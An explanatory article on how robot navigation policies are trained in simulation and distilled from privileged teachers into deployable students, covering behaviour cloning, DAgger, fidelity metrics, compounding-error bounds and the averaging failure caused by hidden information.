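# Distilled robot navigation policies and their failures on real robots

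## How a navigation policy is trained, distilled and put on a robot

A navigation policy is a function that turns a robot's observations into motion commands, many times a second, until the robot reaches its goal. On many current robots, the policy is a neural network trained in a simulator. The network that learns best there often cannot run on the robot, because it needs information that only the simulator has or a bigger computer than the robot can carry. In that case, engineers train a second policy, the student, to reproduce the actions of the first, the teacher. This step is called distillation, and the student is the policy that runs on the robot.

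### The task

A small wheeled robot has to reach a point 10 m away across a cluttered warehouse floor without touching anything. Finke, Martis and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a very similar task in *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation*. In their setup, the policy receives an *observation* ten times a second: range readings or camera images, the robot's recent velocities, the direction and distance of the goal, and the previous command. It returns an *action*, which here consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed (the wheels have rollers that let the robot slide sideways) and a turning rate. Each speed is limited to 0.5 m/s and the turning rate to one radian per second. At top speed straight ahead, the robot would need 20 seconds and 200 actions to cover the 10 m.

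The result of each action depends on the full state of the world, including the exact shape of every obstacle and the grip of the floor. The robot senses only part of this, and the rest is *hidden state*. For example, a flat laser scanner measures distances in a single horizontal plane, so forklift tines below that plane do not appear in the observation. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

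The designer also defines a *reward*, a number that scores how well the robot is doing at each step. Finke and colleagues gave 50 points for finishing and took away 50 for a collision. They added a one-off 10 points for coming within half a metre of the goal, a running reward for progress, and small penalties for passing within 0.7 m of an obstacle and for large or abrupt commands. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time.

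### Reinforcement learning in thousands of simulations

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It does so by trial and error, making actions that paid off more likely. In symbols, it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the value that Finke and colleagues used, 0.99, the 50 points waiting 200 steps away are worth only about 6.7 at the start, which is one reason for also paying the robot for progress along the way.

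The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *RSL-RL* (2025), a paper describing a software library for robot learning, calls a standard in the field. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and raises their probability. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that, without a restraint, such an update would change the policy too much at once. PPO therefore removes the incentive to raise or lower an action's probability by more than a small fraction of its old value, 20 per cent in the warehouse example.

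Training takes a great many attempts. Finke and colleagues used 98,304 actions for each update, which would take a single physical robot 2.7 hours to produce. They instead ran 1,024 simulated robots in parallel and finished training in about two hours on one graphics card. *ADEPT* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2025), a system for training off-road robots, simulated 100 terrains with 100 robots on each. Simulated robots can also fail repeatedly without damaging hardware. The warehouse teacher first ran out of time in most episodes, then collided often, and only after that began to arrive reliably.

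The simulator's sensing, motion and timing differ from those of the physical robot, a problem called the *reality gap*. The common remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the designer varies the simulator's properties from episode to episode so that the policy cannot rely on any one setting. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variety the real world would look to the network like one more variation. They trained an object detector on images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. For driving, there are more properties to vary. Yu and colleagues randomised friction, bounciness, gravity, the robot's mass, outside forces and errors in how the motors follow commands. They also simulated the noise of a stereo depth camera by projecting infrared patterns into the rendered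 scene and running the same kind of matching that a real camera performs.

Randomisation covers only the conditions that developers chose to vary. In ten trials on a real wheeled robot, the policy in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) succeeded 60 per cent of the time indoors and 40 per cent outdoors. Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacles absent from training, such as a small square curb. The robot also sometimes reversed near the goal. The paper attributes this to a reward that penalised backing up and turning equally, so correcting course by reversing could incur a smaller penalty. A student trained to copy this policy, which was not itself a student, would also have learned to reverse.

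### Two ways to copy a teacher

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning on a recording of the teacher at work. In the warehouse example it goes as follows.

1. The trained teacher drives the simulated robot, using its own inputs.
2. At every step the simulator records what the student's sensors would have shown, together with the teacher's action. Finke and colleagues kept 28,838 successful episodes and discarded those that ended in a collision.
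3. The student's weights change so as to reduce the average squared difference between its actions and the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|a_i^{\text{teacher}}-\pi_{\text{student}}(o_i)\right\|^2.$$

Here $o_i$ is the student's observation in the $i$-th recorded step and $N$ is the number of steps in the batch. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, the teacher commands a forward speed of 0.5 and a turn of 0.2, while the student commands 0.4 and 0.5. The error is $0.1^2+0.3^2=0.10$. Because the loss has no term for consequences, the error is the same in the middle of an empty hall as beside a shelf, where the wrong turn causes a crash.

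Behaviour cloning has a second weakness, which lies in the recording. Every state in it is one that the teacher reached. Once the student drives, a small error takes it slightly off the teacher's path, where it has fewer examples to go by and is likely to err again. (How fast such errors can add up is a question with a mathematical answer, which belongs with the measurement of fidelity.)

*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this with a loop in which the student drives during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method and tested it on steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

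1. Begin with a set of teacher demonstrations and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act in the simulator, mistakes included.
3. For each state the student reaches, ask the teacher what it would have done there, and store that action as the label.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, retrain the student with the same squared-error loss, and return to step 2.

The version in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) includes a mixing coefficient, which lets the teacher take some of the actions in early rounds as long as its average share shrinks towards zero. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the teacher indicates whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. Current robotics code often simplifies the loop. The procedure in *RSL-RL* runs the student, relabels its data with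 the teacher's actions, trains on the result and repeats. *GuideWalk* (2026), which distils navigation for a humanoid robot, does the same and also trains a second network to predict the student's future reward, so that further learning can start from the student.

The two procedures can also be used in sequence. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), a project on robot hands, not navigation, ran behaviour cloning for 43 rounds on about 92 million recorded steps, then DAgger for 33 rounds on about 71 million more. In the DAgger phase, the teacher was in control in half of the simulated worlds and the student in the other half. The teacher labelled the student's failed approaches and recoveries without taking over control. Both phases measured error in the same units but on different sets of states, so a loss of 0.10 on the teacher's states is not equivalent to the same loss on the student's own states. The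 loss on the student's states is more relevant to how the robot will drive.

Unlike behaviour cloning, DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state the student reaches. This is easy in a simulator, where the teacher can be given the hidden state, but usually not on a physical robot. For example, a teacher that needs the floor's exact friction cannot label a real run if nobody has measured it.

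### Why engineers distil, and what they give up

People use "distillation" for work with different purposes, but much of it exists because the robot lacks the teacher's inputs. The teacher in *ADEPT* received the complete shape of the terrain, friction, bounciness, gravity and contact forces. These are all *privileged information*, meaning they are available in the simulator but not on the deployed robot. The student had only noisy height measurements and a memory of recent observations and actions. Yu and colleagues avoided training the student directly by reinforcement learning on its own sensors, partly because simulating noisy depth images in bulk is laborious, and partly because a learner with incomplete observations can get stuck in a mediocre way of driving.

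*Learning by Cheating* (2019), an influential paper on automated driving, gave the argument its best-known form. A network that learns to drive from camera images has to learn to see and learn to act at once. If a privileged agent learns to act first, the camera-based student can concentrate on seeing. (The privileged agent in that paper itself learned by imitating an expert, so a teacher need not come from reinforcement learning.)

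Other engineers distil because the robot's computer is small. They train a student with fewer weights, or shrink the existing network by pruning (removing parts of it) and quantisation (storing its numbers with fewer bits). Still others want a controller that a person can read or software can verify, so they copy the network into something like a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the observation.

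Each purpose has its own drawback. A student without the teacher's inputs loses information, a small student loses detail or numerical precision, and a readable controller usually has to replace smooth steering with discrete steps. These problems need different remedies, so when a distilled policy fails on a robot, it matters which kind of distillation produced it. Doubling the robot's memory will not supply missing information about how slippery the floor is, and a better sensor is of little use if the network is too small to interpret its readings.

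A student may also be as large as its teacher, or larger. Finke and colleagues' teacher processed a laser scan through two small convolutional blocks. Their student processes four depth images through three such blocks, and on the real robot it depends on another network, with 25 million parameters, to estimate those images from ordinary cameras. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) used a plain three-layer network for the teacher of the robot's leg and wheel movements, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, for the student. The teacher received ground contacts directly from the simulator, whereas the student has to infer them from its recent sensor readings.

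Training can also use privileged information without a student. PPO trains two networks: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward and is used only during training. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, describes giving exact obstacle positions and wind only to the critic, while the actor learns from onboard sensors. The actor does not copy a teacher, so failures of such a policy are not evidence about distillation.

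### The computers that robots carry

Jetson-class computers, small Nvidia boards with a graphics processor, are at the upper end of the range. Finke and colleagues timed their depth-estimation network on three of them. A set of four images took 19 milliseconds on the newest, the Jetson Thor, 50 on the Orin AGX and 99 on the Orin NX. At ten commands a second, each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, so the Orin NX would have had almost no time left for the policy itself, and the robot carries the Orin AGX. Some robots have weaker computers. The one in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* had a computer too weak for its policy, so the policy ran on a laptop that sent commands to the robot.

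At the lower end are palm-sized drones with a microcontroller, the sort of chip that runs household appliances. Duisterhof, Krishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Seek*, put a learned policy on a Crazyflie, a commercial drone that weighs 27 g before any additions. The drone's own software and reserved space left 33 kB of the chip's 196 kB of working memory, and the program for finding a light source while avoiding obstacles took 20.5 kB of that. The network had six inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and a choice of three actions (forward, turn left, turn right), which comes to a little over 600 weights. It ran 100 times a second and found the light in 94 per cent of 32 representative flights, half with three obstacles in the room and half with none. Duisterhof and colleagues trained the network directly rather than distilling it, and designed the inputs to be few enough that a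 tiny network could learn the task.

The same chip has done more since 2019. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it to fly up to six Crazyflies together among obstacles at up to 2 m/s, with sensing, localisation, communication and control all on board. Newer microcontrollers include circuits made for neural networks. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Ou, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) ran a policy with 1.12 million parameters on one of these, aboard a 56 g drone with an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The policy takes up 1.2 MB when stored as 8-bit numbers and issues 13.3 commands a second. The drone crossed three increasingly difficult courses, with goals 5 to 10 m away, in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. A Jetson Orin NX, which weighs 70 to 100 g and draws 10 to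 25 watts, would outweigh the whole aircraft. This policy too is quantised but not distilled, so running a policy on a small computer does not always require a teacher.

### Success, collision and time

The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot reaches its goal within the time limit and without a collision. The *collision rate* is the share in which it hits something, and the *time to goal* is how long a successful attempt takes. If a collision ends the attempt, every failure is either a collision or a timeout. A success rate of 90 per cent can then mean that the robot crashed in one attempt in ten, or that in one attempt in ten it stood still in front of a gap it could have driven through. Both failures are equally bad for a delivery schedule, but a collision can injure someone nearby, so the collision rate should be reported alongside the success rate.

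Researchers also define success differently. Duisterhof and colleagues counted a flight as successful once the drone came within 0.7 m of the light, while Chiu and colleagues required 0.1 m. Ou and colleagues counted any contact with an obstacle as failure. With several robots, the success rate also depends on whether it counts individual robots or whole teams. When drones had to swap places in one of Chiu and colleagues' simulated tasks, 84 per cent of individual drones arrived without a collision, but the whole team did so in only 48 per cent of runs.

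Time and distance can also mislead because researchers usually average them over successful attempts alone. In Duisterhof and colleagues' simulations, a drone choosing actions at random averaged 3.55 m per successful flight, shorter than the trained policy's 4.21 m. But it reached the light in only 30 per cent of its attempts, compared with 96 per cent for the policy, and mostly when the light was close.

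## What it means for a student to match its teacher

Engineers who report that a student matches its teacher may have measured any of four things. Two can be measured from a recording alone, and the other two require the student to drive the robot. A student can do well on the two recording-based measures and still drive worse or more dangerously than its teacher.

### Four measures of fidelity

The easiest measure to compute is action error on recorded data. It is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's commands, as in the behaviour cloning loss, but computed on runs held out from training.

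A second measure is agreement, the share of decisions in which both policies choose the same action. It suits policies that pick from a short list, such as forward, left and right. With continuous speeds, two networks almost never output exactly the same number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner's average error shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, while the share of exactly correct answers stays at zero. Agreement on continuous commands therefore needs a tolerance, such as 0.05 m/s, and the result depends on that tolerance.

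The third measure is the difference in average return, $J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})$, or in success rate, in closed-loop tests, where a policy's own actions determine what it observes next. Teacher and student run separately from the same starting points.

The fourth is the difference in the rate of safety events, such as collisions, falls or near misses, per run or per hour. Measuring it also requires closed-loop tests, but the difference may not show up in the return. Under the warehouse reward described earlier, a collision turns a gain of 50 points into a loss of 50. If the student collides in two more runs out of a hundred than its teacher, its average return falls by about 2 points per run. Smoother commands in the other 98 runs could offset this loss, leaving the two policies with equal returns but different collision rates.

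The overall agreement rate does not show when a student's errors occur. At 10 decisions a second, a 60-second run has 600 decisions, so a student with 99 per cent agreement differs from its teacher in 6 of them. If these errors come ten seconds apart, each a slightly wide turn in an empty aisle, the next decision corrects each turn and the robot arrives a moment late. But if the robot spends 1.2 seconds of the run, or 12 decisions, close to a pedestrian and all 6 errors occur then, half of its decisions near the pedestrian are wrong, even though agreement over the whole run is still 99 per cent.

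If the errors fell at random, those 12 decisions would contain only 0.12 errors per run on average. The student would probably do worse than that, because most of a recording is uneventful driving, which leaves fewer examples of close encounters, and because the right command in a close encounter can change abruptly with a small change in the observation. *PLOP* (2020), which presents a planner for automated cars, gives a similar example. A planner that ignored traffic lights altogether would be penalized on a recorded benchmark only in the few frames where the car should start to brake.

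Ranking students by how often they agree with the teacher can put the worse one first. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, constructed an artificial task to prove this. One student disagrees with the teacher on a share of decisions that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, yet it earns no reward. The other disagrees on a substantial share however long the task is, but earns a reward of almost $T$ in a task of $T$ steps.

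### Recorded scores and actual driving

Research on automated cars provides the most evidence on how well tests on recorded data predict closed-loop results. The "teacher" there is usually a human driver rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the student is compared with the teacher in the same way.

Squared error is the usual training loss for distillation, but according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), mean squared action error had a correlation of only 0.39 with closed-loop success, accounting for about 15 per cent of the variation. Mean absolute error and two measures that sort errors into classes or apply a threshold had correlations above 0.6.

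*VISTA 2.0* (2021), a simulator built from real driving data, reversed the ranking of two driving policies. The one trained by imitation had a lower steering error on recorded drives than the one trained by a rival method, though both errors were tiny. When the policies drove in the simulator, the rival stayed closer to the centre of the lane and crashed less often, across several kinds of sensor and lighting. A compressed driving policy, discussed later with pruned and quantised networks, also matched recorded actions but failed at driving.

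Newer benchmarks replace action error with scores for collisions, progress and comfort, still computed on recorded scenes. These scores predict closed-loop performance better overall, but not for safety. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published results of eight methods on one recorded and one closed-loop benchmark. The combined recorded score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. The score for progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 on its own, and the collision score only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight methods. Cautious methods did well on the recorded benchmark but lost points in closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time.

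*iPad* (2025), which presents an automated driving system, tested 20 snapshots from a single model's training and found that better collision scores on recorded data went with worse closed-loop driving. The paper suggests this is because other traffic reacts to the car in reality but follows its recorded path in the recorded test. Better comfort scores also went with worse closed-loop driving, because the closed-loop benchmark contains many hazards that call for abrupt braking.

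*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds two more general causes. A recording tests the policy only in states that the expert reached, and it counts a valid alternative as an error. If the teacher passed a pillar on the left, a student that would pass it safely on the right has a large action error. Closed-loop results, however, depend on the details of the simulator and the low-level controller, so the survey recommends at least one recorded test and one closed-loop test. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62 per cent of cases and a rule-based planner in 81 per cent. Better scores on recordings did not reliably lead to better results in these events.

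### Why small errors add up

Part of the gap between recorded and closed-loop results has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a student clones its teacher and, in states from the teacher's runs, chooses a wrong action with probability $e$ at each step. A run lasts $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the student's total cost can exceed the teacher's by an amount that grows with the square of $T$. A simplified version of the argument has three steps.

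1. Until its first error, the student is in states that the teacher would also have reached. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is therefore at most $e$.
2. After an error at step $t$, the student may be somewhere the recording never covered. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left, counting the current one.
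3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first error might come gives

$$e\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)=e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2e.$$

For a student that errs once in 10,000 decisions, a 600-step run gives $T^2e=36$, so the student may lose up to 36 steps' worth of penalty. Doubling the run's length quadruples the bound to 144. For the student with 99 per cent agreement, the bound is 3,600, which exceeds the maximum penalty for a 600-step run and so guarantees nothing. The bound is a worst case that some artificial problems reach but many real tasks do not.

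*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* proves a different bound for DAgger by shifting control from the teacher to the student one step at a time.

1. Let the student drive for the first $t$ steps and the teacher for the rest. At $t=0$ the teacher drives the whole run, and at $t=T$ the student does.
2. Raising $t$ by one changes who chooses a single action. If the two policies agree on it, the cost stays the same. If they disagree, the extra cost is at most some number $u$, because the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.
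3. In the states it reaches itself, the student disagrees with probability $e$ on average. Going from $t=0$ to $t=T$ therefore adds at most $uTe$.

If a wrong action never sets the robot back by more than two steps, the student with 99 per cent agreement loses at most $2\times600\times0.01=12$ steps in a run. But $e$ is now measured on the student's own states, where errors are usually more common, so 99 per cent agreement is harder to achieve. The guarantee also requires enough rounds of training, in theory roughly $uT$, and a student network that can fit all the collected states with low error.

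### Why one wrong action costs more near an obstacle

DAgger's bound depends on $u$, the most harm one wrong action can do if the teacher drives afterwards. In an open hall, one wrong turning command rotates the warehouse robot by at most 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. The teacher turns it back with the next command, so $u$ is about two steps of lost time.

At top speed, the same robot covers 5 cm between decisions. If it is 4 cm from a shelf, one wrong forward command is enough to hit it. No later action by the teacher can undo a collision, and if the collision ends the run, the robot loses all the reward it could have collected in the remaining steps. In that state $u$ is on the order of $T$, so the bound $uTe$ becomes $T^2e$ again, and DAgger has no better guarantee than cloning.

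Bastani and colleagues call such states critical. They also point out that a single narrow gap on the route makes $u$ large, even for a student that never errs in the gap, because $u$ is the largest cost in any state the student might reach. If each error is weighted by its cost, a student that is accurate in the critical states has a bound that grows only in proportion to $T$. In the pedestrian example, this weighting would distinguish between the two students that both have 99 per cent agreement. Bastani and colleagues' training method, VIPER, uses such weights to build decision trees.

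### When cloning avoids the growth

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ bound was a standard argument for DAgger over behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain assumptions cloning does not deteriorate with the length of the run at all. For a teacher that always chooses the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

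$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the student's network could become. The number of steps does not appear.

The proof counts whole runs instead of single decisions. If teacher and student would agree at every step of a run, the run is the same whoever drives, so the student can lose reward only in runs with at least one disagreement, and at most $R$ in each. The share of such runs is the same whoever drives, so it can be measured on the teacher's recordings. Agreement over a whole run is a much stricter standard than agreement per decision. If errors are independent, a student that agrees with its teacher on 99 per cent of decisions will complete a 600-decision run without an error only about 0.24 per cent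 of the time. To do so in 90 per cent of runs, it would need to agree on about 99.98 per cent of decisions.

The result depends on four further conditions.

- The student trains on the logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving a high probability to the teacher's action, and not on a count of mismatches.
- The student uses the same weights at every step, as navigation networks normally do.
- The total reward $R$ stays fixed as runs get longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, though still not to its square.
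- The set of possible students includes an exact copy of the teacher.

Distillation often breaks the last condition. A small network may be unable to represent a large teacher, and a student without the teacher's privileged information cannot reproduce actions that depend on it. Foster and colleagues briefly consider the case where even the best possible student disagrees with the teacher on some share of decisions. The bound for basic cloning then includes that share multiplied by $T$, and in general no better bound is possible. They can keep $T$ out of the bound only by assuming that the best student is close to the teacher in a stricter sense.

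Their experiments were designed to meet the condition by giving each student the same network architecture as its teacher. With a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow as the runs got longer. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the network needed to represent the teacher also became more complex. They also describe an artificial two-step task in which DAgger has a large advantage for a reason unrelated to the length of the run. The teacher's first action is very hard to copy, but the correction at the second step is easy to learn. Similarly, a student too small to copy a teacher's precise path through a doorway might still learn to straighten up afterwards.

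### Continuous commands

Speeds and turning rates are continuous, and Simchowitz and colleagues argue that this undermines the positive result. The proof requires the student to learn exactly which action the teacher takes, but a student choosing continuous values is nearly always slightly off, so it disagrees with the teacher in practically every run.

They then prove that small deviations can grow exponentially. In their setting, the student learns from recordings alone and does not know the dynamics, that is, how the robot's state responds to its commands. Teacher and dynamics are smooth and deterministic. They are also stable, in the strong sense that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both under the teacher's control and with no control at all. The student is smooth too, has no memory, and may add only random noise that is the same in every state. Even so, there are problems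 in which its extra cost is at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the action error achievable on the teacher's states from $n$ recorded runs, and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the student's commands may change. A growth factor of 1.05 per step compounds to about 130 over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The second term caps this growth.

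This is because the recordings contain no examples of how to correct a certain kind of deviation. In a one-dimensional simplification, the robot's offset $x$ from its path changes at each step to either $1.2x+a$ or $-1.2x+a$, where $a$ is the correction, and the student has no information about which. If the student uses $a=-1.2x$, the offset disappears in the first case and grows by a factor of 2.4 per step in the second. Any other smooth rule also fails in at least one of the cases. The teacher is given the correct case, but its runs look the same in both because it never leaves the path.

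In a simulation of the harder problem from the proof, the student's error on held-out recordings kept falling during training, while its performance when it acted for itself kept getting worse. An engineer who stopped training at the lowest held-out error would have picked one of the worst versions of the student. Random commands did better than the learned policies in the long run, because the system settled down by itself unless it was steered wrongly.

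Policies outside the theorem's assumptions can avoid the problem. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better in the simulation. So did action chunking, in which the student chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking new observations. The time between observations lets a stable system settle. But a navigating robot that carries out a chunk of eight actions at ten per second goes 0.8 seconds without reacting. In that time, the warehouse robot can travel 40 cm towards a person who has just stepped out.

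The theoretical results are worse for systems that are unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the student learns only from recordings, its error can double at every step until it reaches a ceiling, whatever kind of policy it uses. This matters more for a drone or a walking robot, which falls if its controller stops correcting, than for a wheeled robot, which stands still.

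These results describe the worst problem in a class, and the walking figure of Foster and colleagues showed no such growth even though it also had continuous actions. The outcome depends on whether the student, acting on the real dynamics, makes its own deviations fade. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if it does, its extra cost stays within a constant multiple of its total action error on the teacher's runs. A recording cannot show whether this condition holds, but pushing the robot off its path in a closed-loop test can provide evidence. The negative theorem also does not apply to DAgger, which collects the teacher's answers in states that the student has reached.

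### What successful demonstrations leave out

How far a cloned student drifts also depends on which runs are in its training data. The warehouse student, for example, learned only from successful episodes. Leaving out failed episodes makes sense because a student that copied the teacher's last actions before a crash would learn to crash.

The filter discards runs that end in a collision, and with them many of the moments in which the robot is too close to a shelf or badly aligned with a gap. A successful run can still include a recovery, but a skilled teacher seldom gets into a position from which it has to recover. The student therefore sees few examples of what to do in those positions.

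A racing-game experiment in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* shows the effect of training data that lacks recoveries from mistakes. A student learned to steer a kart from a human's laps, with about 1,000 examples per lap, on a track floating in space, where a steering error can end in a fall. Adding more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not teach the student to correct its mistakes. With DAgger, the student almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

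In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, much as a privileged teacher reads the simulator's. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned student had no example of jumping from right against one and often got stuck there. More recordings of the teacher did not help, but students trained on their own mistakes learned to get free. On a robot, the same fault would appear as freezing, where the robot stands still although it has a safe way forward.

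Neither experiment filtered its demonstrations by outcome, so they are only indirect evidence about the filter, but they do show that more expert data does not make up for a lack of variety. The theory of Simchowitz and colleagues is consistent with this. Plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the teacher's states are sufficiently spread out around its usual paths and the teacher corrects deviations from them.

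Adding small random disturbances to the teacher's commands during recording, while storing the undisturbed commands as labels, can make the training data more varied. The disturbances push the robot off its path, so the data includes the teacher's commands for returning to it. Disturbances near obstacles will cause some collisions, and deleting those whole runs would remove some of the added variety. Cutting only the last moments before each collision would preserve more of it.

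The same filter can distort fidelity measurements. If the held-out runs were also selected for success, the action error is averaged over states where the robot was driving well. The student may have a low error in those states and a high error in the states that the filter removed.

### Whether a student has to match its teacher

To some extent, differences between the student's and teacher's actions don't matter if the student does the task as well. A delivery company wants its robots to arrive without hitting anyone and doesn't care whether they turn at the same moment as the teacher would in a simulator. There are often several safe routes, and a teacher may have faults that no student should copy, such as the reversing habit described earlier. High action error therefore doesn't prove that a student is bad.

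Showing that a student performs as well as its teacher is difficult because the two can have equal success rates but different collision rates, and equal results in one set of conditions may not hold in another.

*One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) tests how policies cope with changed conditions, though on a robot arm rather than a navigating robot. It compares students distilled with DAgger from a privileged teacher to policies that learned directly from camera images by reinforcement learning. Both kinds had the same architecture, fixed image-processing network and computing budget. In the simulator's usual conditions the two were close, with the directly trained policies ahead by 8.6 per cent in relative terms. After changes such as heavier objects, shifted cameras and random pushes, the distilled students lost about 42 per cent of their success rate, while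 the directly trained policies lost 14 per cent.

On the real arm, the distilled student inserted a peg in 23.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the directly trained policy. In simulation, their success rates had been 78.5 and 82.4 per cent. The student also did worse at pushing a T-shaped block into place on the real arm, succeeding in 30.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 76.7 per cent for the directly trained policy. Each policy made only 20 or 30 attempts at each task, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

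This counts against the idea that similar success in a simulator is enough, but it does not show that closer imitation would have helped. The more robust policy was not trained by imitation, and the teacher could not be used on the real arm because it needed the simulator's exact object positions. Marangola and colleagues suspect that optimising for the task itself leads to better generalisation than copying actions. If that is correct, a student could match its teacher closely in training and still inherit little of its robustness.

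How much fidelity matters therefore depends on where the safety evidence comes from. Developers who want to rely on thorough tests of the teacher need the student to behave like it, above all in states where one wrong action could have serious consequences. If they test the student itself, in closed loop and in conditions as varied as those it will meet, its resemblance to the teacher adds little evidence of safety. Collisions may be so rare that these tests need a very large number of runs. Comparing the two policies can then help developers choose what to test, starting with places where they disagree close to an obstacle.

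## When the teacher used information the robot does not have

More training cannot remove every difference between the student's actions and the teacher's. In simulation, a teacher can use information that the robot's sensors do not provide, such as what stands behind a shelf. If the student cannot infer this information from its own observations, it cannot reproduce the actions that depend on that information. Robotics researchers call this the *realizability gap*.

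Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, describe the full state as a pair $(c,s)$. The student observes $s$, and only the teacher also knows the context $c$. Several full states can therefore look the same to the student, which they call state aliasing. They split the student's imitation error into two parts:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\delta.$$

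The first part of the error comes from the limits of the student's network, and a larger network can reduce it. The second part, $\delta$, comes from aliasing and remains at any network size, so the error $e$ in DAgger's bound $uTe$ cannot fall below $\delta$.

Privileged information does not always create a gap between teacher and student. The simulator may give the teacher the exact distance to a shelf, but the student's laser scanner measures that distance anyway. The exact floor friction matters only if the teacher drives differently on a slippery floor.

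### The student learns the teacher's average action

Suppose a tall pallet stands 1 m ahead of the warehouse robot, with room to pass on either side. Behind the pallet, out of the robot's view, a parked forklift blocks the left route in half of the runs and the right route in the other half. The teacher's input includes the forklift's position, so it turns left or right at 0.5 rad/s, toward the open route. The student's observation is the same in both cases.

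If the student commands a turning rate $x$ after observation $o$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-x)^2\mid o\right]=\operatorname{Var}(a\mid o)+\left(\mathbb{E}[a\mid o]-x\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the teacher's turning rate. The student has no influence on the first term. The second term is zero when $x$ equals the teacher's average action for that observation, which here is $\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(-0.5)=0$. The student with the lowest possible loss therefore drives straight at the pallet.

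The student that crashes into the pallet has a loss of 0.25. A student that always turned left would be right half the time and wrong by 1 rad/s the other half, so its loss would be 0.5, twice as high. But it would never hit the pallet, and its only drawback would be a detour in half of the runs.

The average is also dangerous when one side is more common. If the teacher turns left in 80 per cent of runs, the student learns to turn left at 0.3 rad/s. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 m/s and has to move 50 cm sideways to clear the pallet. The teacher does this within 87 cm of forward travel. The student turns more gently and has moved only 33 cm sideways after 1 m of forward travel, so it hits the corner.

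*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved the matching result for students that output a probability for each action and train on cross-entropy, the usual loss for such policies. The best student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's probabilities over all the states that share an observation. At the pallet, such a student chooses left or right at random ten times a second. Each choice turns the robot by 0.05 radian, and after two seconds the turns have mostly cancelled out, typically leaving it about 13 degrees from its original heading. The robot oscillates and still drives more or less at the pallet. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" when a student can learn its actions only as an average.

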